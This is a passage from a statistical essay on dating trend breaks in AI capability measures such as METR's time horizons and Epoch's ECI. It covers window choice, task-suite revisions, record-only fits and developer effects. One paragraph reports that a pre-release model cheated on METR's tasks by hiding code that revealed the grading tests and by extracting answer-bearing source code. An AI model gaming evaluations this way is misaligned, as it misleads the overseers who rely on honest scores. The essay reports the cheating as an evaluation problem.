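An analyst who plots the scores, notices that the line seems to bend at one particular model, and tests only that date has searched every date by eye. This is likely after a surprising model, because nobody would have proposed the date if the model had scored on trend.

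### A break in steady data

An invented series has twelve models, released two months apart, on a trend that rises by a steady 15 points a year. Their distances from the trend, in order, are 1.5, 3, −1, 1, −2.5, 0.5, −3.5, −2, 1, −1, 3.5 and 2.5 points. None is extreme for a scatter of 2.5 points. The table shows the results an analyst would get from testing each break date that leaves at least three models on each side. The p-value is the chance of an *F* at least this large in data with no break, if the analyst had chosen that date in advance.

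| Break after model | Slope before | Slope after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 17.6 | 23% |
| 4 | 11.7 | 19.3 | 6% |
| 5 | 9.0 | 19.5 | 8% |
| 6 | 11.7 | 22.6 | 2% |
| 7 | 10.4 | 21.9 | 3% |
| 8 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 3% |
| 9 | 12.8 | 25.5 | 13% |

Every row shows a speed-up, and three of the seven would pass a 5% test. The date with the strongest result has a slope ratio of 1.94. But with seven dates tried, the chance of finding a result at least that strong in a steady series could be as high as 16%, so this is weak evidence.

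The Andrews thresholds would not have prevented the mistake, because the largest *k* × *F* in this example is 12.4, above the 5% threshold of 10.78 for a search over the middle half of the sample. Hansen warns that the test finds far too many breaks in small samples. In his example, a search through US GDP data from 1960 to 2011 gave a p-value of 0.8% by the Andrews method. He then simulated data with no break, repeated the whole search on each simulated series, and counted how often the result was as strong. The p-value rose to 10.6%. The Andrews thresholds also assume that the explanatory variable keeps the same distribution throughout the sample, and the calendar date does not meet that assumption. Simulation is therefore safer for AI trends.

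No version of the break-date search is much use for judging a model released last week. The search usually excludes break dates in the first and last 15% of the sample, because a line fitted to one or two models is nearly meaningless, and the test remains weak near those limits. Andrews devised a separate test for the end of a series, which compares the newest residuals with every earlier run of the same length. With one new model and eight earlier ones, there are only eight comparisons, too few to establish that the new result is a one-in-20 event.

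### One line or two in METR's data

Korenblit, a data-science student, fitted a straight line and a bent line to METR's time-horizon data, allowing for error in the human task times. The fitted break fell in early 2024, when the slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14. Korenblit then weighted the two lines by how well each predicted data left out of the fit, and the bent line got 64% of the weight. Korenblit calls this "a lean, not a clear win", which seems right, because the bend barely improved the predictions. That small improvement is also a good reason to doubt that the slope rose more than sevenfold.

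The break date matters because it helps narrow down the cause. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* had suggested a break around the release of o1, which would point to reasoning models. Korenblit's break, like the April 2024 break in the ECI, comes too early for reasoning models to explain it. People on forums have proposed cleaner training data and reinforcement learning on checkable problems before models wrote out long chains of reasoning. Training on human ratings is a poor candidate because developers were already using it in 2022. But Korenblit's fitted date, like the ECI's, is too uncertain to settle the cause.

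### How TasteVal dated its break

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found a much clearer break and searched for it more carefully. Their paper, *TasteVal*, tests how well AI models design and interpret experiments on eight AI research tasks. Its main score is a compute multiplier. If the best human expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a result and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2.

Jaffe and Sherburn calculated *F* at every release date with at least three models on each side. It peaked at 26.5 on 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 came out. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before that date and every 3.0 months after it. They accounted for having searched many dates by repeating the search on 3,000 series with no break, which they generated by reshuffling the residuals from a single line. Fewer than one in 1,000 of these series produced a peak as high.

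Jaffe and Sherburn ran the same search on a second measure, the quality of a model's final result regardless of computing time. *F* peaked at 7.2, on the same date as before. With 17 models in the fit, an ordinary Chow test at that date would give a p-value of about 0.8%. The simulated searches gave 12%, so they kept a single line, with a doubling time of 14.6 months. An analyst who had taken the date from the first measure and tested it on the second would probably have reported a break in both.

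Uncertainty about the break date also widens the uncertainty about the new rate. Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times and chose the break date afresh each time. The chosen date was the release of GPT-5.2 in 48% of the draws and GPT-5.4 in 20%, with most of the rest at other nearby releases. The 95% interval for the new doubling time was 1.7 to 5.0 months. Fixing the date at GPT-5.2 would have narrowed it by about a quarter, to 2.3 to 4.8 months.

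Even the wider interval doesn't account for how the slope might have differed with another set of releases, because every draw used the same models. As a partial check, the analysis was repeated without the two newest models, and 82% of draws still showed a break, compared with at least 91% under every other variation.

GPT-5.2 would not have been convincing evidence of a break when it came out. Its multiplier of 0.28 was more than double the 0.12 of Claude Opus 4.5, released a few weeks earlier, but GPT-5.4 later scored only 0.21. The search could not have tested for a break at GPT-5.2 until at least two more frontier models had appeared.

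### Remedies and their costs

The cleanest remedy is to fix the window, the test and the threshold before the next release, so that a surprising score can't influence them. Forecasters can do something similar by recording their predictions. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits a forecast from January 2026, which gave a middle 60% range of about 15 to 40 hours for the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, which made the error hard to explain away. But fixed rules are rigid, so an analyst who had committed in 2023 to using all data since 2019 would have been slow to recognise the speed-up. A rule written now also isn't fully independent of past results, because whoever writes it knows what happened in 2024.

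Another remedy is to use the surprising model to form a hypothesis and test it only on later models. For example, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 59 minutes, the long window of March 2025 predicted about 3 hours for February 2026, and the short one about 10. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66, clearly favours the short window, but that evidence took almost a year to arrive. Over the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, doubling times of 196 and 89 days predict a rise from 5 hours to 6.5 and 9 hours respectively, both well inside Opus 4.6's interval.

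Instead of choosing one window, an analyst can average across several, giving more weight to those that have predicted later scores well. Epoch AI's cross-validation produces the kind of prediction errors needed to set these weights. With few models, however, the weights depend on how much error the analyst expects. If two windows start with equal weight, the Opus 4.6 result raises the short window's weight to 87% if predictions typically miss by one doubling, but only to 70% if they typically miss by one and a half. Averaging also reacts slowly to a real break, because the window that has just become correct has no record of accurate predictions yet.

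The last option is to publish the result for every reasonable window, as METR did in January 2026 and as Anthropic did with three break dates for Claude Mythos Preview. This is the most transparent option, but the analyst still has to decide which windows are reasonable, and a reader who needs one forecast gets a range from 3.6-fold to 17-fold growth a year. Agreement between windows is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the windows all include the same newest models.

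Reporting many versions at least shows which choices affect the result. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with different treatments of the human task times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human finished. Individual time horizons moved considerably, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

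## How the task-horizon trend moved from release to release

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported two doubling times for METR's trend, 212 days for models since 2019 and 104 days for models since the start of 2024. The second looked unreliable because, as *METR Time Horizons* notes, it depended on only six data points. Both figures predate every model in the table below, so those models are a fair test of them.

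The two forecast columns extend each trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. METR estimated that model's horizon at 56 minutes on its original tasks and 60 minutes on the suite it adopted in January 2026. The first four rows use the original tasks, and the last three use the newer suite. All horizons and forecasts are in hours.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 212-day forecast | 104-day forecast | Next doubling time reported |
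|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 1.6 (0.8–2.8) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 135 days (2025 only) |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 2.3 (1.1–4.7) | 1.6 | 2.8 | 135 days (2025 only) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 2.7 (1.3–5.8) | 2.2 | 5.6 | 131 days (since 2023) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 4.8 (1.8–21) | 2.3 | 5.8 | 131 days (since 2023) |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 6.6 (3.3–17.5) | 2.6 | 6.9 | about 123 days |
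| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 12 (5.3–66) | 3.1 | 10.0 | about 123 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | at least 16 (8.5–55) | 3.8 | 15.1 | about 105 days |

Every model beat the long trend's forecast, o3 by half a doubling and Mythos Preview by two doublings. The short trend's forecasts were much closer. Six of the seven models came within a third of a doubling, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell a full doubling short. Some of that agreement is luck, since a different starting model would shift every forecast. METR also could only give a lower bound for Mythos Preview.

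For each of the first four models, both forecasts lie inside METR's interval. GPT-5.2 was the first model whose interval excluded the long trend, and METR published its score in February 2026. Someone who waited for a single model's interval to exclude the seven-month doubling time would have waited almost eleven months. The run of results above the long trend was informative earlier, because much of the error in each interval is common to all models.

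### GPT-5 and its reception

Many people found GPT-5 disappointing. They had expected a leap comparable to the one from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. ChatGPT also switched users automatically between a version of GPT-5 that reasons at length and one that doesn't. METR tested the reasoning version, so some users probably judged a weaker model than the one on METR's plot.

GPT-5 was an ordinary release on that plot. Its horizon of 2.3 hours was half a doubling above the long trend and a quarter of a doubling below the faster, short trend. If models typically land half a doubling from the trend line, that horizon is about 1.5 times as probable under the short trend as under the long one. This is weak evidence against a slowdown. In a progress report covering that summer, METR (2025) wrote that capabilities might recently have advanced even faster than the long-term trend.

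The disappointment with GPT-5 makes more sense given what people had hoped for. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that developers would reach a horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, by greatly expanding reinforcement learning and getting very large training runs to work. GPT-5 fell 1.8 doublings short of that. Greenblatt noted that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, including GPT-5's, had produced no very large jump. In the same post, Greenblatt still found that the doubling time had shortened in 2025. Greenblatt could reasonably lower the odds of a sudden leap while raising the estimated rate of progress, because these are different hypotheses.

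Frequent releases also made GPT-5's improvement look small. The previous record holder, xAI's Grok 4, had come out a month earlier with a horizon of 109 minutes, and GPT-5's was only 27% longer. Compared with the original GPT-4, GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long, or 4.7 doublings in 29 months. The leap people wanted from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did happen, but most of it came through models that OpenAI and its competitors released in between.

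METR's later revision makes the reception look even less fair. On the original tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 0.55 doublings longer than that of o3, which was released 113 days earlier. That is a pace of one doubling every 204 days. On the new tasks, the gap is 0.82 doublings and the pace is one doubling every 137 days. The change of tasks raised GPT-5's own horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, an increase larger than its original lead over o3.

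### Two releases in one week

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version of GPT-5 built for programming, came out on 19 November 2025. METR estimated its horizon at 2.7 hours and called it an on-trend improvement over GPT-5. That description fits the long trend, which gave 2.2 hours for that date, but the short trend gave 5.6 hours. The horizon had grown by less than a quarter of a doubling in the three and a half months since GPT-5, so an analyst who had already adopted the faster rate could have taken the result for the start of a slowdown.

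Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days later, and METR estimated its task horizon at 4.8 hours, an apparent gain of 0.8 doublings over Codex-Max. The two models' intervals overlap heavily, so some of the difference may be noise, but GPT-5.2 then scored higher still. Codex-Max's low score was a poor guide to the frontier, because a better model was about to be released.

### Time Horizon 1.1

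On 29 January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which replaced its task suite and the software it used to run the tests. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed another 53, often because the original had confusing instructions, a scoring error or an easy way to cheat. The suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number estimated to take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

METR replaced Vivaria, the system it built in 2023, with Inspect, a widely used framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and the change had mixed effects. When METR ran the original tasks on both, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes on Vivaria to 78 on Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, probably because its prompts and tools suited them, but METR found no systematic pattern in which tasks gave different results.

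METR also ran three models on the new tasks using the old software, which isolates the effect of the tasks:

| Model, tested on Vivaria | Original tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 minutes | 56 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

The oldest model's estimated horizon fell by a third, and the newest model's rose by almost a quarter. The implied doubling time between GPT-4o and o3 fell from 101 days to 79, although METR had changed only the tasks. The weaker models' estimates may have been especially sensitive to the change in tasks because their horizons are between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with task length.

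The doubling time for all models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Part of the drop came from a change in the models used, since METR re-tested only 14 of its 33 models and the new fit used 11 record-setting models instead of 17. METR attributes the change to the new tasks, which it says come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. It considers the new suite better and the change worth making.

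The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this seven-year average hid a change in the growth rate. METR had no new scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it combined their old scores with the new scores for other models. In the combined series, growth is faster at the end, and a straight line fits slightly less well than before.

### Claude Opus 4.6, from 14.5 hours to 12

METR published a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the mood as having gone from "feverish to panicked" and gave the pace of progress as a doubling roughly every seven months, a figure METR had by then revised for recent models. Much of the surprise came from comparing the new result with that old trend, which it exceeded by 2.2 doublings. It exceeded the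 short trend of March 2025 by half a doubling, which is unremarkable given such a wide interval.

METR's publication schedule also made the jump look more sudden. A full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks of work, including six runs on each task and checks for cheating, and delays vary. METR published GPT-5.2's horizon 55 days after the model's release and Opus 4.6's after 15 days. Readers therefore saw the record rise from 6.6 to 14.5 hours within 16 days, although the models had come out eight weeks apart.

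On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Two days later *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gave Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours. This was 0.27 doublings lower than before the correction, equal to about a month of progress, although the model and its test results had not changed.

A small change to the curve can have this effect when a model's horizon is longer than most of the tasks. Suppose a model passes 75% of four-hour tasks and the slope *β* in METR's logistic formula is 0.9. The curve then crosses 50% at 13.6 hours. If a penalty makes the curve 10% flatter but leaves it at 75% at four hours, the crossing moves to 15.5 hours. When a model's horizon is in the middle of the suite, the many tasks on both sides of the 50% point hold the crossing in place.

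### Why long horizons are hard to measure

The suite had few tasks hard enough to constrain the success curve for Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* counts 19 software engineering tasks with an estimated human time above 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five. The estimate of where its success rate reached 50% therefore depended on those five failures and the tasks it solved inconsistently. In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, within weeks of introducing it.

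The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. METR had successfully timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. The original suite had fewer than half as many long tasks, but six of them were human-timed.

ErnestScribbler estimated how errors in the human times affect the horizons. Including the uncertainty in those times widens the horizons' intervals by 14%. If METR's participants were all fast or slow by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. METR also averages only successful attempts, which favours quick people on hard tasks. Counting the failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

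These errors barely affect the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler names one possible exception that the public data can't rule out. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, whose times would understate how long those tasks take a typical professional. The newest models' measured horizons would then be too short and the measured trend too slow.

On 8 May 2026, METR published an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Claude Mythos Preview's task horizon. Most of that range is above 16 hours, the limit of reliable measurement. The range spans 2.7 doublings, or eleven months of progress at a doubling time of 123 days, so the score was too imprecise to determine whether Mythos Preview was months ahead of the trend, on it or somewhat behind.

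Cheating caused a separate problem in June. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic tools. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. On another, the model extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR found that the horizon depended heavily on how it detected and scored cheating. Adding longer tasks doesn't remove that dependence, and counting cheating runs as failures can make a capable model look weak.

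A time horizon may also mean less as tasks get longer. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* argues that a one-hour debugging task is hard to divide, but a project of several months usually consists of shorter jobs that different people can do in parallel. METR already refuses to count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task. If most month-long projects are collections of shorter tasks like this, a model that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might manage much longer ones with good record-keeping. Its horizon would then rise abruptly without a matching jump in ability. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't work completely, because dividing a project well is itself a long task.

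### The doubling time before and after Mythos Preview

The reported doubling time for METR's trend fell from about 123 days before Mythos Preview to about 105 days after it. A rough reconstruction shows that this drop is too large for one model to have caused.

A line fitted to the horizons of nine leading models on the new tasks has a doubling time of 125 days, close to the reported 123. The models, which date from March 2023 to February 2026, are two versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5, Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. The line predicts a horizon of 11.8 hours for the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A horizon of 16 hours is 0.4 doublings above that, and adding it to the fit shortens the doubling time by two days. Even 55 hours, the top of METR's interval, would shorten it only to 115 days. Shortening it to 105 days would take a horizon of more than 300 hours for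 Mythos Preview.

So something other than Mythos Preview must have changed between the two reports, most likely the start date of the trend line. Dropping the two GPT-4 models, which moves the start to 2024, gives a doubling time of 93 days without Mythos Preview and 95 with it. Mythos Preview, at 16 hours, was slightly below that trend. The reported 105 days falls between the results for the two windows, and a different selection of models from 2024 could explain the remaining gap.

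The reconstruction is crude because METR's own fit includes more models. Adding them would give Mythos Preview even less influence on the fit, though, so the conclusion probably holds. Arguments over whether Mythos Preview broke a trend rely mainly on other measures and on what caused its gains, because METR's scale could barely measure it.

### METR's capability update of November 2026

METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026 in response to the ceiling. Kinniment and colleagues kept the time horizon, with diagnostics to show how well it was working, and modelled a separate index called the MCI. They also added more open-ended tasks and tasks with far longer estimated human times than those in the old suite.

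The exponential trend continued on tasks that a computer can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months (110 days), which is roughly tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* had estimated the same tenfold growth from the January data and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. By November, this measure showed no sign of a slowdown.

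The apparent speedup to a 3.6-month doubling time depends on the earlier figure used for comparison. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original plot's doubling time as four months, which matches METR's January 2026 figure for models since 2023. The change from four months to 3.6 is modest. But the plot METR first published in March 2025 had a doubling time of seven months, so someone who remembers that number would conclude that progress had suddenly become almost twice as fast.

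November's estimate of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra shouldn't be compared directly with the older scores either. The rise from 16 hours for Mythos Preview reflects different tasks as well as better models, and in January a change of tasks alone raised GPT-5's score by more than half a doubling. The November estimate is still a useful check on *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, which raised its forecast for the end of 2026 from 24 hours to more than 100 after Opus 4.6. The original forecast now looks too low, and the revised one may be too high.

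Models did worse on work that requires judgment. In one task, METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff scored the results. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's bar was evidently lower than practical usefulness. In another task, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

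These grades show improvement, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal categories a year apart. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. OpenAI found a similar gap in its own data, with its models doing worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original suite. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so the horizon trend may measure progress on the kind of work where models improve fastest. If so, a future model could score far above the trend without a similar jump in judgment-heavy work, including much of AI research.

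### Releases, tasks and windows compared

The next table compares how much each kind of change affected the doubling time. The single-model rows come from the nine-model reconstruction, and the others use METR's published fits.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours | 128 days | 125 days |
| Adding Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours | 125 days | 123 days |
| Ten months of releases to January 2026 (original tasks, since 2023) | 191 days | 165 days |
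| New suite in January 2026 (since 2023) | 165 days | 131 days |
| Starting in 2023 instead of 2019 (new suite) | 196 days | 131 days |
| Starting in 2024 instead of 2023 (new suite) | 131 days | 89 days |

The two most discussed releases of early 2026 each changed the rate by 2% or 3%. METR's new suite changed it by about 20%, and each change of window changed it by about a third. The effects of releases add up, as the third row shows, but ten months of releases still changed the rate less than the new suite did.

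Even that row partly reflects the choice of window. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by 26 days on the original tasks, but the estimate since 2024 rose slightly, from 104 days to 109. The 2025 models continued at the faster rate that Kwa and colleagues had already measured, without speeding up relative to the 2024 models, and this lowered the averages that still included older, slower years.

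## Which models enter the fit, and how developers are weighted

After choosing a window and a set of tasks, an analyst has to decide which models to fit. METR and Epoch AI usually use a record-only fit, which includes only the models that beat every earlier score. This suits a forecaster who wants to know when any AI system will first reach a given ability, because a mediocre model from a small company doesn't affect the answer. But choosing models by their scores also affects the slope of the fitted trend.

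### Slowdowns that leave no points

A fit that includes only record-setting models can miss a slowdown entirely. Suppose the frontier rises by 15 points a year for two years and then stays flat for a year. After the third year, the fit still gives a slope of 15 points a year, because no new model has entered it. Fitting the best score available on each day, including the flat year, gives 11.1 points a year.

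One release that fails to set a record is weak evidence of a slowdown. *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (2010) studies records in a series with independent scatter around a rising line. With the running example's figures (15 points a year, a scatter of 2.5 points and a model every two months), about 28% of models would set no record even on a steady trend. With a model every two weeks, the share rises to 69%.

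Measurement error also affects which models count as records. On Epoch AI's list, Gemini 2.5 Pro qualified with a score of 144.6, two points above o1. Its 90% interval (142.6 to 147.3) overlaps o1's (140.9 to 143.7), so a small revision to the scores could remove Gemini 2.5 Pro from the fit.

### The best of several models

More releases also raise the expected best score. If models are equally good on average and their scores vary independently, the expected best score is 0 standard deviations above average for one model, 0.56 for two, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, going from two models a quarter to ten raises the expected best score by 2.4 points, or two months of progress. If developers made that change over two years, it would add 1.2 points a year to the frontier's slope, about as much as the 5-point surprise added in the eight-model example.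 The extra slope would disappear once the number of releases per quarter stopped growing.

The effect is similar when the underlying trend is rising. Record-setting models are on average 0.9 points above the line through all models when a new model comes out every two months, and about 2.4 points above it when one comes out every two weeks.

Records can even keep coming without any progress. If models were independent draws from a fixed distribution, the hundredth would have a 1% chance of setting a record, and all hundred would produce about five records. But *Records in a changing world* explains that if the number of contenders grows exponentially, records eventually arrive at a constant rate. A steady supply of records is therefore weak evidence of progress unless we also know their sizes. If scatter follows a normal distribution, going from 10 models a quarter to 20 adds only another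 0.8 points, so extra releases can't explain a trend of 15 points a year. *On the records* (2017) cites a similar finding by Yang that population growth was not the main reason Olympic records fell so quickly.

Records are also high partly because of luck in measurement, which a retest would remove. Errors that all models share don't add to this luck, so the figures above are upper estimates for models tested on the same tasks.

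### How METR and Epoch AI select models

METR can't test every release. It prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, and sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. It warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 it still had no time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.5, whose Pro version had set an ECI record the month before.

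METR measured Claude Sonnet 4 at 75 minutes after o3 had already reached 94, so *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, goes too far when it says that METR adds only models it expects to push the frontier. But when METR re-tested its models in January 2026, one reason it left a model out was that the model had been far from the frontier when released. This hardly matters for a fit that uses only record-setting models, but most of the re-tested models were record-setters, which leaves little data for any other kind of fit. If testers also hurry to measure models already reputed to be strong, the surprises that reach the plot will tend to be positive.

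Epoch AI, which usually has many more models to choose from, prepared its data in four ways for its study of acceleration:

| Data used | What it corrects | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Records on release | Removes models that never affected the frontier | Ignores time since the last record |
| Named releases: main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Keeps disappointing flagships and removes minor variants | Leaves out other developers |
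| Best score on each day | Counts periods without a record | Makes frequent releases look like faster progress |
| Daily best, interpolated between records | Removes most of that effect of release frequency | Can't fill the gap after the newest record |

A plot of the best score to date stays flat between records, so it falls behind a rising trend. If the trend is 15 points a year and records arrive once a year, the plot is on average 7.5 points below the line through the records. If records arrive every two months, it is 1.25 points below. A switch from yearly records to one every two months would look like about 6 points of extra progress. Drawing a straight line from each record to the next avoids this, but it doesn't correct for the number of models released, and the best of ten models tends to beat the best of two.

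Daily data also contain far fewer independent observations than days. To check whether its ranking of curves was stable, Epoch AI dropped whole blocks containing 10% of the daily points, because removing a single day would have changed almost nothing.

### Why models from one developer are not independent

Two new models from the same company often share most of their training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) distinguishes pretraining, in which a model learns from text, from the reinforcement learning that follows. A developer can build several releases on one pretrained model. One reader, replying to Lifland (2026) in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, took Anthropic's pretraining chart as confirmation that Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 share a pretrained model. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) inferred from matching dates that two unreleased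 Anthropic models were other versions of public ones. The two models in each pair scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points apart, about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace.

Models from one company also share its methods and commercial practices. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* notes that OpenAI readily releases models that use a lot of computing power for each answer, while Anthropic and Google rarely do. If Anthropic changed that policy, its next score could jump even if the underlying model were no better.

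When models are tested on the same tasks, a company's training habits can give its successive models similar residuals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of METR's tasks in the two- to four-hour range. *How to game the METR plot* counts only six such tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training on them for safety reasons. Training may have had the opposite effect on Claude Opus 4.6, which did unusually well on a few research-engineering tasks, including one that it passed on every attempt and Opus 4.5 had failed on every attempt. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. If the strength comes from Anthropic's methods, its later models will probably have it too, and their high scores will partly repeat the evidence from the same few tasks.

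*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) roughly estimates how much the developer matters by relating models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, release period and company. Company effects explain 14% to 34% of the differences between models, progress shared by all companies 3% to 10%, and factors specific to one model 32% to 47%.

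On those figures, differences between companies account for between a quarter and a half of the variation that compute and shared progress don't explain. If we treat that share as the correlation between two models from one company, four such models carry as much information about the field as 1.6 to 2.4 independent ones. The estimate is crude because the regression covers models of many sizes and gives each company a fixed effect, so when a company speeds up, part of the change is counted as unexplained variation.

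### Dividing a surprise between a developer and the field

A hierarchical model lets developers differ while still learning from one another. For model *i* from developer *j*, it can take the form

$$y_{ij} = (a + \alpha_j) + (b + \beta_j)\,t_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

The field's line has height *a* and slope *b*. Developer *j* has an offset *α<sub>j</sub>*, which raises or lowers its whole line, and a slope difference *β<sub>j</sub>*. The analyst assumes that offsets and slope differences vary around zero and estimates how large they usually are. The larger the slope differences usually are, the more each developer's estimated slope depends on its own models rather than on a single slope fitted to all the developers' models.

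The same approach can estimate how much each possible cause contributed to a surprise. Suppose developer A's new model is 5 points above A's old trend line. The excess could come from a shift in the whole field, a shift at A, or something specific to that model. Suppose each of these effects is typically 2.5 points. The table shows the best estimate of each effect, in points, first from the surprising model alone and then after one more release.

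| Evidence | Whole field | Developer A | First model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's model at +5 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Then another A model at +5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Then a developer B model at +5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Then a developer B model at 0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Another strong model from developer A makes a fluke less likely, but a field-wide change and a change at A alone remain equally likely explanations. Only a release from a different developer, B, changes that balance. B's result is compared with B's own earlier trend, so it can be useful without beating A's score or setting a record. A fit that includes only record-setting models discards this evidence whenever B is behind.

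The hierarchical model spreads a change in one developer's slope across its estimates in a similar way. Suppose there are five developers with equally good data. The slope fitted to each developer's data alone has a standard error of 5 points a year, and developers' true slopes typically differ from the field's by 5 points a year. If new releases raise one developer's separately fitted slope by 10 points a year and the other four stay the same, the hierarchical estimate rises by 6 points a year for that developer, 2 for the field and 1 for each of the other developers.

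The assumed size of the differences between developers is the weak point, because only a handful of companies compete at the frontier and we can learn little from their past about how much they usually diverge. What counts as a developer difference also changes over time. A new training method starts as one developer's advantage and becomes part of the field's progress when others copy it.

### A change of leader

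The frontier can bend even when the rate of improvement that developers share has not changed. Suppose developers A and B both improve by 15 points a year, with B 6 points behind. At month 12, B starts using a better training method and improves by 27 points a year until the gains run out a year later, when it returns to 15. A stays at 15 throughout.

| Month | A | B | Frontier | Frontier's pace over the previous six months |
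|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 134 | 140 | – |
| 6 | 147.5 | 141.5 | 147.5 | 15 a year |
| 12 | 155 | 149 | 155 | 15 a year |
| 18 | 162.5 | 162.5 | 162.5 | 15 a year |
| 24 | 170 | 176 | 176 | 27 a year |
| 30 | 177.5 | 183.5 | 183.5 | 15 a year |
| 36 | 185 | 191 | 191 | 15 a year |

An analyst who sees only the frontier finds an 80% acceleration starting at month 18, six months after B sped up. Month 18 is when B took the lead, so the date is a poor guide to the cause. Plotting the developers separately would have shown that B sped up from month 12 and A didn't speed up at all. But it couldn't have shown at month 24 whether B was about to slow down.

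Something similar may have happened to the real frontier. OpenAI made four of the first five reasoning models to set ECI records, so the frontier after September 2024 was largely OpenAI's trend. In November 2026, nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments on LessWrong, that the 2024 speed-up happened at OpenAI and is not visible in Anthropic's models. Anthropic's slope roughly doubled in late 2025, and the company then caught up and took the lead. On this account, each company sped up once, perhaps for the same reason, and combining the two speed-ups would wrongly suggest that the frontier had become four times as fast. The data for each company are sparse, as nostalgebraist admits, but the argument is a good reason to check who set the records before counting a second break.

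The choice of developers also changes the measured speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared progress on the AECI since October 2025 with the earlier rate. The slope ratio was 1.9 with Anthropic's models alone and 1.4 with all developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR offers two explanations for the gap, according to a summary by Globaia. If Anthropic trailed the frontier in 2025, some of its gain came from catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. If other developers had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, those models' scores were too high, and 1.4 understates the speed-up.

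### When to follow one developer and when to follow the field

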